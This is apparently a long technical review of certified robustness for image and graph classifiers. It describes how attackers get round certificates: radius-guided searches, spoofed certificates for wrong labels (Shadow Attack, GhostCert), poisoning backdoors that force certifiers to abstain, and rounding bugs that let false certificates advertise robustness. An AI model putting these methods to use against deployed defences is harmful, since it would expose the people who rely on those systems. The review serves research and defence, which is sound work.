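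Training a model for a larger radius in the same norm can weaken its protection against other kinds of change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained a series of models against ℓ∞ changes of increasing size. On their scale, 100 means that a model does as well against an attack as one trained on that attack. Making the training limit eight times larger raised the ℓ∞ score from 72 to 88, but lowered the average score on six unforeseen attacks from 42 to 32. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 84% to 71%. Even the worst of these models did better on the unforeseen attacks than an undefended one, which scored 14.

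Both of these experiments, like Engstrom and colleagues' tests, used uncertified models. They show how models trained to resist changes measured in one norm respond to other kinds of change. Certified models probably respond similarly, because their training also concentrates on one norm. Training a single model against several types of change can narrow this gap in protection, but it has drawbacks that a later section examines.

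### Patches of another shape, size or number

Patch certificates cover changes that norm-based certificates do not, but they depend on assumptions about where the altered pixels are. Zhou and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker changes pixels only within a single square, which can be anywhere in the image but has a known maximum size.

The proof for a masking defence against patches needs at least one mask that hides everything the attacker has changed. If the attacker places two small stickers in opposite corners, a mask that hides one leaves the other in view. Every masked copy then contains some of the attacker's pixels, so the classifier may give all the copies the same wrong label, and the defence raises no warning. The proof fails even if the two stickers together cover less area than the single patch it allows.

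Shape matters for a similar reason. A straight line of 25 pixels has the same area as a 5 by 5 square but doesn't fit inside it, so a certificate for the square does not cover the line. Chiang and colleagues took networks trained against square patches and computed new certificates for other shapes with about the same number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy for 25 pixels was 30% for squares, 29% for lines and 25% for the worst rectangles. On MNIST, it was 60% for squares but only 32% for lines. So a network's learned robustness often carries over to new shapes, sometimes almost entirely, but a defender still has to run the verifier again for each shape because the original certificate doesn't carry over.

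A defender could instead drop the assumption about shape and certify against changes to any k pixels. Such a certificate covers lines, scattered dots and several stickers at once, but only for small k. Chiang and colleagues report that random ablation, a rival method for this threat, certified 69% of CIFAR-10 pictures against a change to one pixel and 45% against changes to ten pixels, or about 1% of the picture.

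Extending a certificate to more pictures also led to more false alarms in Zhou and colleagues' tests. At the setting that brought certified accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, their detector raised a warning on 83% of the unaltered ImageNet pictures that the model had classified correctly. A looser setting left a gap of 0.5 points and gave false warnings on 49%, compared with 16% for an older method. A checkpoint with human inspectors might work with many false alarms, but few automatic systems could.

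### Changes that should alter the answer

A certificate can cover too much as well as too little. If the certified region around an image includes pictures of something else, the model is provably wrong about those pictures.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this on a classifier whose developers had proved that it keeps the right label on at least 87% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. That limit is large enough for an attacker to turn black into a fairly dark grey and white into a light one, and so to fade out one stroke and sketch in another. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same blank grey square, so no classifier could be both correct and certified on two different digits.

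The researchers altered test digits in two ways. For 100 random digits, a program looked for a similar training digit of another class and moved the picture towards it as far as the limit allowed. For another 50, one of the researchers edited the pixels by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label, which happened for 37% of the automatic pictures and 88% of the handmade ones.

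On the 100 automatic pictures, the certified classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, as its certificate would suggest, but it agreed with the human raters on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade pictures it agreed with them 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but the classifier's developers had wrongly assumed that no change of up to 0.4 could turn one digit into another.

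Training a network to resist changes makes the problem worse, but undefended networks have it too. Of the automatically generated images that people relabelled at a limit of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new human label to a third, and an adversarially trained network gave it to none. Tramèr and colleagues found that models did progressively worse when trained for larger ℓ∞ changes, and that even training for changes below 0.1 left a model more vulnerable than no defence. Rotating and shifting the digits during training helped, but models trained for large limits still did worse than the undefended network.

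Such classifiers can still score well because the test data never expose the fault. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly pure black and white, so few are half-faded. A network can rely on some feature that separates the classes in this uniform dataset, without using the strokes a person would look at, and still pass both the accuracy test and the verifier.

Tramèr and colleagues trace this failure and the gaps described earlier to the mismatch between norms and human judgement. For a given picture, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a picture of something else. Because of the mismatch, there are usually harmless changes larger than ε*, such as a shift or a tint. Any certified radius therefore either leaves those harmless changes uncovered, if it is below ε*, or covers a change that ought to alter the answer, if it is above ε*.

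They also prove that finding a measure of distance under which every picture of the same thing is closer than any picture of something else is at least as hard as solving the original classification problem. With such a measure, one could classify any new picture perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

How much this matters outside MNIST depends on the radius. Tramèr and colleagues show that an ℓ2 change of 19 can replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. Current ImageNet certificates reach a radius of about 1.0, far too small to include that change. Even turning a traffic light five pixels wide from red to green has an ℓ2 size of about 7. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the largest limit in De Palma's results, reliably misled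 human labellers. For everyday photographs, then, the danger would come with certified radii much larger than current ones.

A certified radius is more likely to include changes that alter the right answer when that answer depends on faint detail. Suppose the only sign of disease in a greyscale medical scan is a shadow 30 pixels square and 0.02 darker than its surroundings. Removing it is an ℓ2 change of 0.6 and an ℓ∞ change of 0.02, so it falls within both certificates used in the table of six changes. A classifier with either certificate on that scan would provably give the same answer with or without the shadow. Before accepting a radius, a developer would need to know the smallest change that matters for the task, and can't learn that from a general benchmark.

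### Attacks on the training data and the model

Certificates for altered inputs also leave out attacks on the training data and on the model itself.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of the training data. If enough pictures of stop signs carry the label "speed limit", the model may mislabel every real stop sign, and the certifier may then confirm that small perturbations won't change the wrong label. A developer can detect the damage by measuring accuracy on clean data, unless the attacker targeted only a few inputs missing from the test set.

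A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, usually through the training data, so that a chosen mark or pattern in the input triggers a chosen answer. Backdoors are hard to notice because accuracy on ordinary inputs stays normal. An input certificate gives some protection, because its proof applies to the finished weights however they were produced. If adding the trigger changes a clean picture by less than the picture's certified radius, the trigger cannot alter the answer. But an attacker can choose a larger trigger, such as a bright sticker, and some backdoors target the certifier itself.

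Model theft involves no perturbation. The attacker sends ordinary inputs, records the answers and trains a copy on them. Stable answers do not make a model harder to copy. The attacker can later use the copy as the substitute model in an attack that perturbs inputs.

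## Does knowing the certified radius make an attack easier?

Knowing the certified radius makes attacks modestly easier, mainly for attackers who already know a lot about the model. They can use the radius to look for a perturbation that works just outside it, measured in the certificate's own norm, an idea Cullen and colleagues developed in *Et Tu Certifications*. Attackers can also get round a certificate by making a change it doesn't cover, such as a rotation.

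### How certificates guide the search

The attacker starts at the original picture and looks for an altered version that the model gets wrong. No such version lies within the certified radius, so the first step can go beyond that radius. If the model still gives the original answer there, the new point has its own certified radius, which rules out more of the surrounding area. The attacker remembers every certificate and skips the areas they cover.

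Once the model gives a wrong answer, the attacker can use certificates in a different way. The wrong answer also has a certified radius, and every picture within that radius gets the same wrong answer. The attacker can therefore move back towards the original picture by almost that distance and know, without checking, that the attack still works. Repeating this makes the perturbation smaller each time.

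Suppose a picture of a panda has a certified radius of 0.6. The attacker steps to a distance of 0.65, where the model still answers "panda" with a radius of 0.15, so no point closer than 0.8 in that direction changes the answer. The attacker then steps to 1.0, where the model answers "gibbon" with a radius of 0.12, and can move back to just over 0.88 and still get "gibbon". After two steps, the attacker knows that the model first changes its answer along this line somewhere between 0.8 and 0.88.

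A radius gives a distance but no direction. To find a direction, the attacker follows the gradient that shrinks the top label's lead fastest, which requires access to the model or a good substitute. The attacker also needs a radius for each altered picture along the way, because the original picture's radius is only enough to plan the first step.

The method can also miss a smaller perturbation that leads to a different wrong label, because the picture keeps its first wrong label as the attacker moves back.

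### The measured gain

Cullen and colleagues tested the attack on smoothed versions of ResNet-18, a small image network, with the noise level σ at 0.5 and at 1. They assumed a white-box attacker who also knows σ. They ran up to four standard attacks for comparison, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the picture in repeated steps along the gradient, came closest to the new attack each time. The table gives the new attack's result first and PGD's second. The last column gives the median ratio of the perturbation's size to the certified radius of the original picture.

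| Pictures | σ | Success rate | Median ℓ2 size | Median size ÷ certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 1.82 / 1.96 |
| MNIST | 1 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 1.90 / 2.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 1.56 / 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 1.56 / 1.77 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 2.27 / 3.11 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 2.57 / 2.88 |

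Every perturbation the attack found was larger than the certified radius, so it did not refute any certificate. Defenders can also use the results, because a successful attack sets an upper limit on the radius that can be certified for that input. For a typical CIFAR-10 picture, the attack succeeded at 1.56 times the certified radius, so a better proof could extend that radius by at most 56%.

The ImageNet medians make the gain look larger than it is, because they cover only successful attacks and the new attack succeeded on far fewer pictures. With σ at 1, its median perturbation was 58% smaller than PGD's, but its median ratio of perturbation to certified radius was only 11% smaller. The pictures that PGD broke must have had certified radii roughly twice as large, so PGD was also succeeding on harder pictures. With σ at 0.5, the gain is 44% when measured by perturbation size but 27% when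 measured by the ratio. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where both attacks broke nearly all the pictures, the two measures give similar gains, between 7% and 15%.

The choice of settings contributed to the difference on ImageNet. If an attack could succeed on more than 90% of pictures, Cullen and colleagues chose the settings that did so with the smallest perturbations relative to the certified radius. Otherwise, they chose the settings with the highest success rate. With σ at 1, PGD's chosen settings therefore broke more than 90% of pictures, while the new attack's broke about half. Cullen and colleagues also compared the attacks over a wide range of settings and report that the new one stayed closer to the certified radius at every success rate. This comparison is better evidence than the medians, although two attacks with the same success rate may still break different pictures.

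The cleanest comparison is in an appendix, where Cullen and colleagues attacked a larger CIFAR-10 network trained for large certified radii. With σ at 0.25, both attacks succeeded on every picture, so their medians cover the same pictures. The new attack's median was 0.83 and PGD's was 1.03, a 19% improvement. At higher noise levels the new attack again succeeded less often than PGD. When σ was 1, it succeeded on 59% of pictures and PGD succeeded on 98%.

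It is hard to tell where the gain in this experiment comes from, because Cullen and colleagues did not test a version of their attack that works the same way without certificates. This network's certified radii were tiny, and the typical perturbation was about 24 times as large as the radius, so skipping such a small region can't save much. The certificates found later in the search may have helped more, or the new attack may adjust its steps better than PGD does.

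Making a perturbation 10% to 20% smaller would rarely affect whether a person notices it. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a perturbation of 0.92 changes each value by about 4.2 grey levels, and one of 0.83 changes it by about 3.8. The reduction could matter more against software that looks for altered inputs, or when an attacker has a strict size limit.

The saving in time is larger. With σ at 0.5, the new attack took about half a second per CIFAR-10 picture and 4.5 seconds per ImageNet picture, while PGD took 2.2 and 51 seconds. An attacker with thousands of pictures to alter might care more about speed than about the size of the perturbations.

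### How strong was the competition?

Cullen and colleagues claim in their abstract that their attack finds the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks. The significance of this figure depends on how well they ran the other attacks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks with the same limit on queries to the model. They argue that reported results for new attacks tend to be over-optimistic because each team uses its own models, settings and computing budget. They also found that implementations of the same attack can give very different results, and that some contain programming errors.

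The ImageNet results show signs of this problem. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which is designed to find small perturbations, had a median of 33 with σ at 0.5, about 29 times that of the new attack. A gap this large suggests that Carlini-Wagner was a poor fit for smoothed models or had unsuitable settings. Cullen and colleagues chose settings using 500 pictures for most experiments, but could use only 50 for PGD and Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet. AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, was too slow for a wide search over settings. The comparison with PGD is therefore the only one that gives a useful measure of the gain.

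Cullen and colleagues also tried the attack on a small MNIST network certified with interval bound propagation, and they report an advantage over PGD there too. This suggests that the idea isn't limited to smoothing, but they had not fully explored the settings of either attack. No one seems to have independently replicated their results yet, or compared the attack with others under AttackBench's rules.

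### Finding the weakest parts of a graph or picture

Certified sizes can also help an attacker when one perturbation affects many answers at once. The attacker must then choose which answers to target, and those with small certified sizes are likely to be the easiest to change.

*Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) applied this to graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network using the links between them. The attacker may add or remove a limited number of links and wants the model to misclassify as many members as possible. Here a member's certified size is the number of link changes that provably cannot alter its label. Wang and colleagues modified existing attacks to give more weight to members with small certified sizes.

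They also compared weights based on certified sizes with simpler ones. On Cora, a standard test network, one existing attack left the model 71% accurate. Random weights weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 75%. Weights based on how many links each member has brought accuracy down to 70%, and weights based on certified sizes brought it down to 66%. Across three networks and four attacks, certified sizes lowered accuracy by one to six percentage points more than the better of two simple measures of a member's connections. So the certificates contain useful information that an attacker couldn't get just by counting links.

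Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, did the same for image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian. They computed a certified radius for each pixel and directed PGD towards pixels with small radii. This improved the attack by 14% on average and 54% at best, in relative terms. The attack took 11% longer to run.

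Qu and colleagues found that the radii have to be reasonably accurate to help an attack. On one collection of photographs, PGD alone left 39.7% of pixels correctly labelled, and PGD with radii from smoothing left 30.9%. With radii from a very rough estimate of the model's Lipschitz constant, PGD left 41.6%, so the attack was weaker than with no radii. The radii also did not help when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, because a small radius shows that a label is easy to change but not which label will replace it. The guided attack changed 95.3% of pixels to the chosen label, compared with 96.5% for an existing attack designed for the purpose.

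The two papers share an author, Binghui Wang, and use nearly the same method, so they are not independent confirmations. Unlike *Et Tu Certifications*, they attack ordinary models with no certificates. The attackers computed the radii themselves from noisy copies of the input and used them only to rank pixels or members of a network, so a defender who published nothing would have been just as exposed.

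A defender also cannot easily remove this information. Qu and colleagues point out that a pixel's radius reflects the model's confidence in its label, so completely hiding the differences between radii would mean giving every label the same score, which would make the model useless. Training on the guided attack helped only a little, raising the share of correctly labelled pixels by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points compared with training on ordinary PGD.

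### The radius compared with knowledge of the model

The graph and segmentation experiments show roughly how much damage a standard white-box attack does alone, and how much more it does with weights based on certified sizes. The table gives the accuracy that remains after each version of the attack. The first three rows are for segmentation with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, and the last two are for a graph where the number of links the attacker may change is 20% of the original total.

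| Test | No attack | Standard attack | Attack guided by certified sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, everyday photographs | 94% | 40% | 31% |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | 95% | 58% | 51% |
| ADE20K, varied scenes | 79% | 18% | 15% |
| Cora, links changed after training | 84% | 71% | 66% |
| Cora, links changed before training | 84% | 62% | 55% |

The certified sizes account for 6% to 17% of the total loss of accuracy in the segmentation tests and about a quarter in the graph tests. The rest comes from the standard attack, which needs no certificates.

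Access to the model helps an attacker much more than knowing the certified radii does. Qu and colleagues compared white-box and black-box versions of their guided attack at the same perturbation sizes. At an ℓ2 size of 10, the white-box version left 14% of pixels correct and the black-box version left 53%, a gap of 39 percentage points. In the table, adding the radii to a standard attack lowers accuracy by at most 9 points. The black-box attacker could still see the model's confidence scores, so the gap comes mostly from having to estimate gradients instead of computing them.

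An attacker doesn't always need the exact model, though. Wang and colleagues designed link changes against one graph network and tried them on a related one. With these changes, the second network's accuracy was only two to three percentage points higher than the first's. An attacker could therefore compute certified sizes on a substitute model and still get most of the benefit.

A published radius gives a white-box attacker no new information, because the attacker can already run the certifier. In the main experiments of *Et Tu Certifications*, PGD had access to the same vote shares from which the new attack computed its radii. The 7% to 19% gain therefore measures how much using the radius helps an attacker, and is little evidence of the harm done by publishing it. Cullen and colleagues also found that, in some conditions, the attack still found smaller perturbations when the attacker overestimated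 σ by 50%.

Black-box attackers can move a successful perturbation back towards the original input without a certificate. They try a point halfway, check whether the model is still wrong, and repeat. This takes extra queries but requires only the model's predicted label. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, use a search of this kind in an attack that borrows its mathematics from randomised smoothing and works even if the defender has no certificate. They look for a distribution of noisy, altered inputs that the model mostly gets wrong, then count the errors to prove a minimum success rate for new inputs drawn from it.

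*Contract And Conquer* (2026) describes another black-box attack that narrows its search without using certificates. The attacker builds a substitute model, attacks it and tries the result on the real target. After each failure, the attacker searches a smaller region with a new substitute. Under certain conditions, this provably finds an adversarial example.

A published radius would most help a black-box attacker who otherwise sees only labels. In the simple version of smoothing, which sets the runner-up's share of the votes to one minus the winner's, the radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(pA), where pA is the lower bound on the winning label's share. An attacker who knows σ can therefore calculate pA from the radius. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the radius is 0.64, pA is 0.9. This gives the attacker a confidence score that falls as a perturbation gets closer to working. None of these experiments compares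 a black-box attacker who sees labels and radii with one who sees only labels, so they don't measure how much risk a company would add by returning a radius with every answer.

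## Can an attacker make the certificate mislead or fail?

An attacker can obtain a valid certificate for a wrong label, stop a system from certifying its answers, or exploit a program that issues false certificates. Only a false certificate breaks the guarantee, and the known cases come from errors in the code, not in the theorem. In the other two cases, the certificate works as designed, and the harm comes from people expecting more than it guarantees.

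### Valid certificates for wrong labels

A system can use certificates to decide which answers to accept. In the standard arrangement, as Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it, the system tries to certify each picture it receives at a chosen radius, accepting the answer if it succeeds and abstaining if it doesn't. Ordinary attacks often fail this check because they stop just past the point where the label changes, where the certified radius is close to zero. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues expected that such a picture would probably trigger an inspection. To pass the check, an attacker needs a wrong label with a large enough certified radius. The result is a spoofed certificate, which is valid but belongs to a picture that the attacker has already altered and the model gets wrong.

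The mathematics doesn't rule out a misleading certificate. In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate of any size may belong to a right or wrong label, so its existence doesn't show whether somebody has attacked the input. Their example, similar to the classifier that answers "panda" to every picture, gives one label 75% of the votes on every input. With σ at 0.5, every picture would get a radius of about 0.34. The radius is a safe distance from the nearest input with a different label, although researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. If the picture is already adversarial, the nearest input with a different label may be the original.

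Certificates do limit spoofing attacks, because the perturbation must be at least as large as the certified radii of the original and altered pictures added together. The classifier gives the right label to every picture within the first radius and the wrong label to every picture within the second, so the two regions cannot overlap. To turn a picture with a radius of 0.4 into a misclassified one with a radius of 1.2, an attacker has to make a change of at least 1.6, and the difficulty is making that change inconspicuous.

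In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) produced misleading certificates with the Shadow Attack. It drops the usual limit on the size of the perturbation and instead penalises features people tend to notice, such as rough texture and changes of colour. The resulting perturbation is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which can have a large ℓ2 norm. The attack searches for a pattern that makes the model misclassify many noisy copies of the picture at once, which gives the wrong label a large certified radius. It succeeded on every test picture that the smoothed classifier had labelled. A version restricted to grey patterns succeeded on 98.5%.

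The table gives the mean certified radius before and after the attack.

| Pictures | σ | Unaltered | Altered and misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered pictures had larger radii on average than the real ones. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10, where the altered pictures looked safer. On ImageNet, the altered pictures had radii about equal to those of the real ones at the lowest noise level and much smaller at the other two. The attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet picture, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

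Altered ImageNet pictures have smaller radii on average than unaltered ones, but the two groups overlap too much for a defender to separate them reliably by radius. With σ at 0.5, the radii in each group have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If they roughly follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the two means would accept about 27% of the altered pictures and reject about 30% of the unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, a cut-off would reject more unaltered pictures than altered ones. Cullen and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii, since they often lie near a boundary between labels, but they call this a heuristic with no theory behind it.

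*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can get a wrong label certified with much smaller changes than the Shadow Attack makes. Its attack, GhostCert, alters only the parts of the picture that most influence the model's answer, and follows the outlines of objects so that the changes have natural-looking edges. On one photograph with a certified radius of 0.40, the Shadow Attack made an ℓ2 change of 13.3 and produced a wrong label with a radius of 1.14. GhostCert made a change of 4 and produced a wrong label with a radius of 1.23.

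The tests used 100 correctly classified ImageNet pictures for each combination of model and noise level σ, and assumed a white-box attacker who knows σ. Against a smoothed ensemble, which averages the scores of three networks, GhostCert fooled the model on nearly 100% of pictures with σ at 0.25, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of pictures and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. More noise made it harder for both attacks to obtain a chosen label. With σ at 1, the certificates that GhostCert obtained from the ensemble had smaller radii than those of the original pictures.

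The strongest defence tested was DensePure, a smoothed vision transformer with a denoiser in front. With σ at 0.25, GhostCert fooled it on 30% to 100% of pictures, depending on how large a change the attack could make, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack. GhostCert's spoofed certificates had similar or slightly smaller radii than the Shadow Attack's. DensePure makes spoofing harder but doesn't stop an attacker who can make larger changes.

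Vo and colleagues also ran a user study in which people saw pairs of altered pictures, one from GhostCert and one from the Shadow Attack, and chose the more natural one. They chose GhostCert's picture 74% of the time at the smallest perturbation size and about 60% of the time at the three largest, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that GhostCert's changes are less noticeable than the Shadow Attack's, but the study didn't test whether people would overlook them if they could also see the unaltered picture.

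Spoofing works without refuting the theorem or exploiting an error in the code, and both research teams say that the certificates they obtained are true. The mistake is to treat proof that small changes won't alter a label as proof that the label is right or that nobody has altered the picture. That conclusion would also require assuming that no attacker can make a change larger than the radius. Cullen and colleagues think the only reliable signal a certifier gives today is the absence of a certificate, but an attacker can cause that too.

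### Forced abstention

A certificate protects the label, but it doesn't guarantee that the system can still certify a slightly altered picture. Suppose a system accepts only pictures with a radius of at least 0.5, and one picture has a radius of 0.64. An attacker can reduce that radius by up to the size of the change they make to the picture. A change slightly larger than 0.14 might bring the radius below 0.5 and make the system abstain, even though the label is guaranteed against any change smaller than 0.64.

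Vo and colleagues attacked a single smoothed network, aiming for a particular wrong label, and counted how often it abstained. With the noise level σ at 0.5 and changes of size 2, which were usually too small to spoof a certificate, the network abstained on 84% of pictures. At the other two noise levels it abstained on only 8%, so the effect depends heavily on the defence's settings.

An attacker who can influence training doesn't need to compute a new perturbation for each picture. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, planted a backdoor that makes certification fail whenever a small mark appears in the input. They added 1% more pictures to the training data, each with the mark and a random label. Since the mark doesn't go with any one label, the network learns to give no label a clear lead on marked pictures,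 and the verifier can't prove that the answer is stable.

They tested this on MNIST. For a network with ordinary training and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02, the verifier could normally certify 88% of marked digits. After the poisoning it could certify only 16%, and only 3.5% in a separate run with the same amount of poison. Half as much poison still cut the share to 9%. Certification of unmarked digits fell by at most six percentage points across all their poisoning experiments on MNIST, so a developer who tested the network before release would see little wrong.

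According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 1% of the data can reduce certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. That figure comes from an attack stronger than poisoning alone, in which the attacker trains the network and supplies it to the victim. That network still labelled 98.6% of marked digits correctly, but at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 the verifier could certify none of them, whereas it certified 95% for a clean network. Poisoning alone reduced the certified share by at most about 85 points. The effect was also weaker on a larger network for recognising traffic signs, where the certified share fell from 50% to 32% at one limit and from 20% to 10% at another.

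Networks trained specifically for certification behaved differently at the larger limits. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the verifier still certified 94% of marked digits after the poisoning. But averaged over the limits tested, these networks labelled only 9% of marked digits correctly, so most of the certificates were probably for wrong labels. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that such training rewards confident answers even when the labels are meaningless. The same poisoned data can therefore make one network abstain and another produce spoofed certificates.

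Of three existing backdoor defences tested, two detected nothing, because they look for a mark that pushes pictures towards one particular label. The third removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean data, and it raised the certified share of marked digits only from 16% to 38%.

When a system abstains, something else has to handle the input, such as a human reviewer or a simpler program. Lorenz and colleagues describe the effect with two formulas. If the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, then

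average cost = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

average performance = (1 − a) × performance of the model + a × performance of the fallback

One of their examples is an app store that scans updates for malware and sends uncertified ones to human reviewers. Suppose the store receives 10,000 updates a day, the scanner abstains on 3%, and each review takes ten minutes. The store needs 50 hours of review a day, or about seven reviewers. Now suppose an attacker hides the trigger in shared code that many honest developers use, and the scanner abstains on 90% of updates. The store would need 1,500 hours of review a day, or nearly 190 reviewers.

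With only seven reviewers, the store has three poor options. It can let updates pile up, including urgent security fixes. It can use a less accurate automatic check, which lowers its overall accuracy almost to that of the check. Or it can accept uncertified updates whenever the queue gets too long, but an attacker could fill the queue and then submit malware. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle every input, since the abstention rate on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to the rate under attack.

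This requirement is weaker if attackers can mark only a small, known share of the inputs, but one mark often affects many people. In another of their examples, an attacker puts a sticker on a road sign, and every self-driving car that uses the affected model has to hand control to its driver.

The theorem also holds when an attacker forces the system to abstain, and the certifier is right to refuse. But certified accuracy on test data does not reliably predict how often the system will be able to answer. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that researchers develop a separate guarantee that puts a proven upper limit on how often an attacker can make a system abstain.

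### Gaps between the proof and the running code

A programming or rounding error can make a certificate false even though the theorem behind it holds, because the implementation does not perform exactly the calculation the theorem describes.

Some of these errors are ordinary bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two in a published certifier based on Lipschitz bounds. One made the program certify any output in which all labels had the same score. The other made it miscalculate the Lipschitz constant of networks with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier, which left its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that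 radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits. Somebody who publishes a model online could use such a bug to advertise robustness the model doesn't have.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier and used Dafny, a tool for checking programs, to prove that its code is correct. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its certified accuracy was only 0.22 percentage points below the old program's. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 19 hours, but this is needed only once per network. The new certifier handles only simple, fully connected networks. The CIFAR-10 network reached a certified accuracy of 36% at a radius of 0.14, far below the 78% that Tobler and colleagues cite for more advanced designs with unverified certifiers.

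**Rounding in the certifier.** Because computers round the result of each operation, the reported radius can be slightly too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples between the true radius and the reported one. Their attack moves towards the nearest point where the label changes, then tries many tiny variations, as fine as the number format allows. The success rates below should all be zero, or close to zero for smoothing, which allows a 0.1% chance of error.

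| Model | Certifier | Successful attacks inside the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | exact formula | about 50% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | exact formula | up to 23% |
| Very small network for two MNIST digits | β-CROWN, a bound-based verifier | 2.6% |
| Small network for all MNIST digits | exact search | 16% |
| Smoothed classifier for MNIST | randomised smoothing | up to 21% |

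These rates depend on measuring the perturbation with ordinary rounded arithmetic, which can make it look slightly smaller than it is. When Jin and colleagues required the true size to be within the radius, the rates fell to about 5% for the random linear classifiers and at most 0.16% for the ones trained on digits. They did not apply this stricter test to neural networks.

Most of these attacks have little practical value. In one case the radius was wrong only in the thirteenth decimal place, and an adversarial example so slightly inside the radius is no more dangerous than one just outside it. The risk is greater when someone can choose the model so that rounding errors grow. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that they could still attack after reducing the reported radius by 0.1, so subtracting a small safety margin isn't a reliable fix.

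They proposed rounded interval arithmetic instead. The certifier replaces each number with an interval, always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and reports the lower end of the final radius. They proved that this makes any certifier sound if its theorem is sound and each of its operations has an interval version. They found that this change stopped all the attacks on the random linear classifiers, but they did not test it on neural networks.

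*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) identifies a deeper problem with randomised smoothing, caused by rounding. The method's proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby pictures. But when a computer adds noise to a value and rounds the result, the last digits contain traces of the original value. A classifier built to detect these traces can often tell which picture a noisy copy came from, so for that classifier the two sets of copies hardly overlap.

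Voráček and Hein built a simple classifier of this kind. Smoothing gave it a certified radius of 1.26 at one point, although a point only 0.82 away had a different label. They also described a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each of which had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier for a known set of test pictures and a normal network for everything else. Voráček and Hein compare this to the carmakers who programmed diesel engines to recognise an emissions test.

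Their repair generates the noisy pictures directly in whole grey levels, using random integers, so no telltale digits remain. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, the repaired certificates were almost the same as the originals, which suggests that normal training doesn't produce this problem. The repair added less than 1% to the running time when they reused the same noise for every picture. With new noise for each picture, certifying one took 32 seconds instead of 10 on CIFAR-10, and 129 instead of 9 on ImageNet. Reusing noise is reasonable for a fixed set of test pictures, but in a live service an attacker who learned the noise could choose pictures to exploit it, so new noise would be safer.

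A certifier can handle its own rounding correctly and still prove something about the wrong program, because the network may do its arithmetic differently on another computer. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down. The answer is 1 if the computer uses 64-bit arithmetic or does the subtraction first. The order of operations in a real network depends on the hardware, the software and even the number of pictures the computer processes at once.

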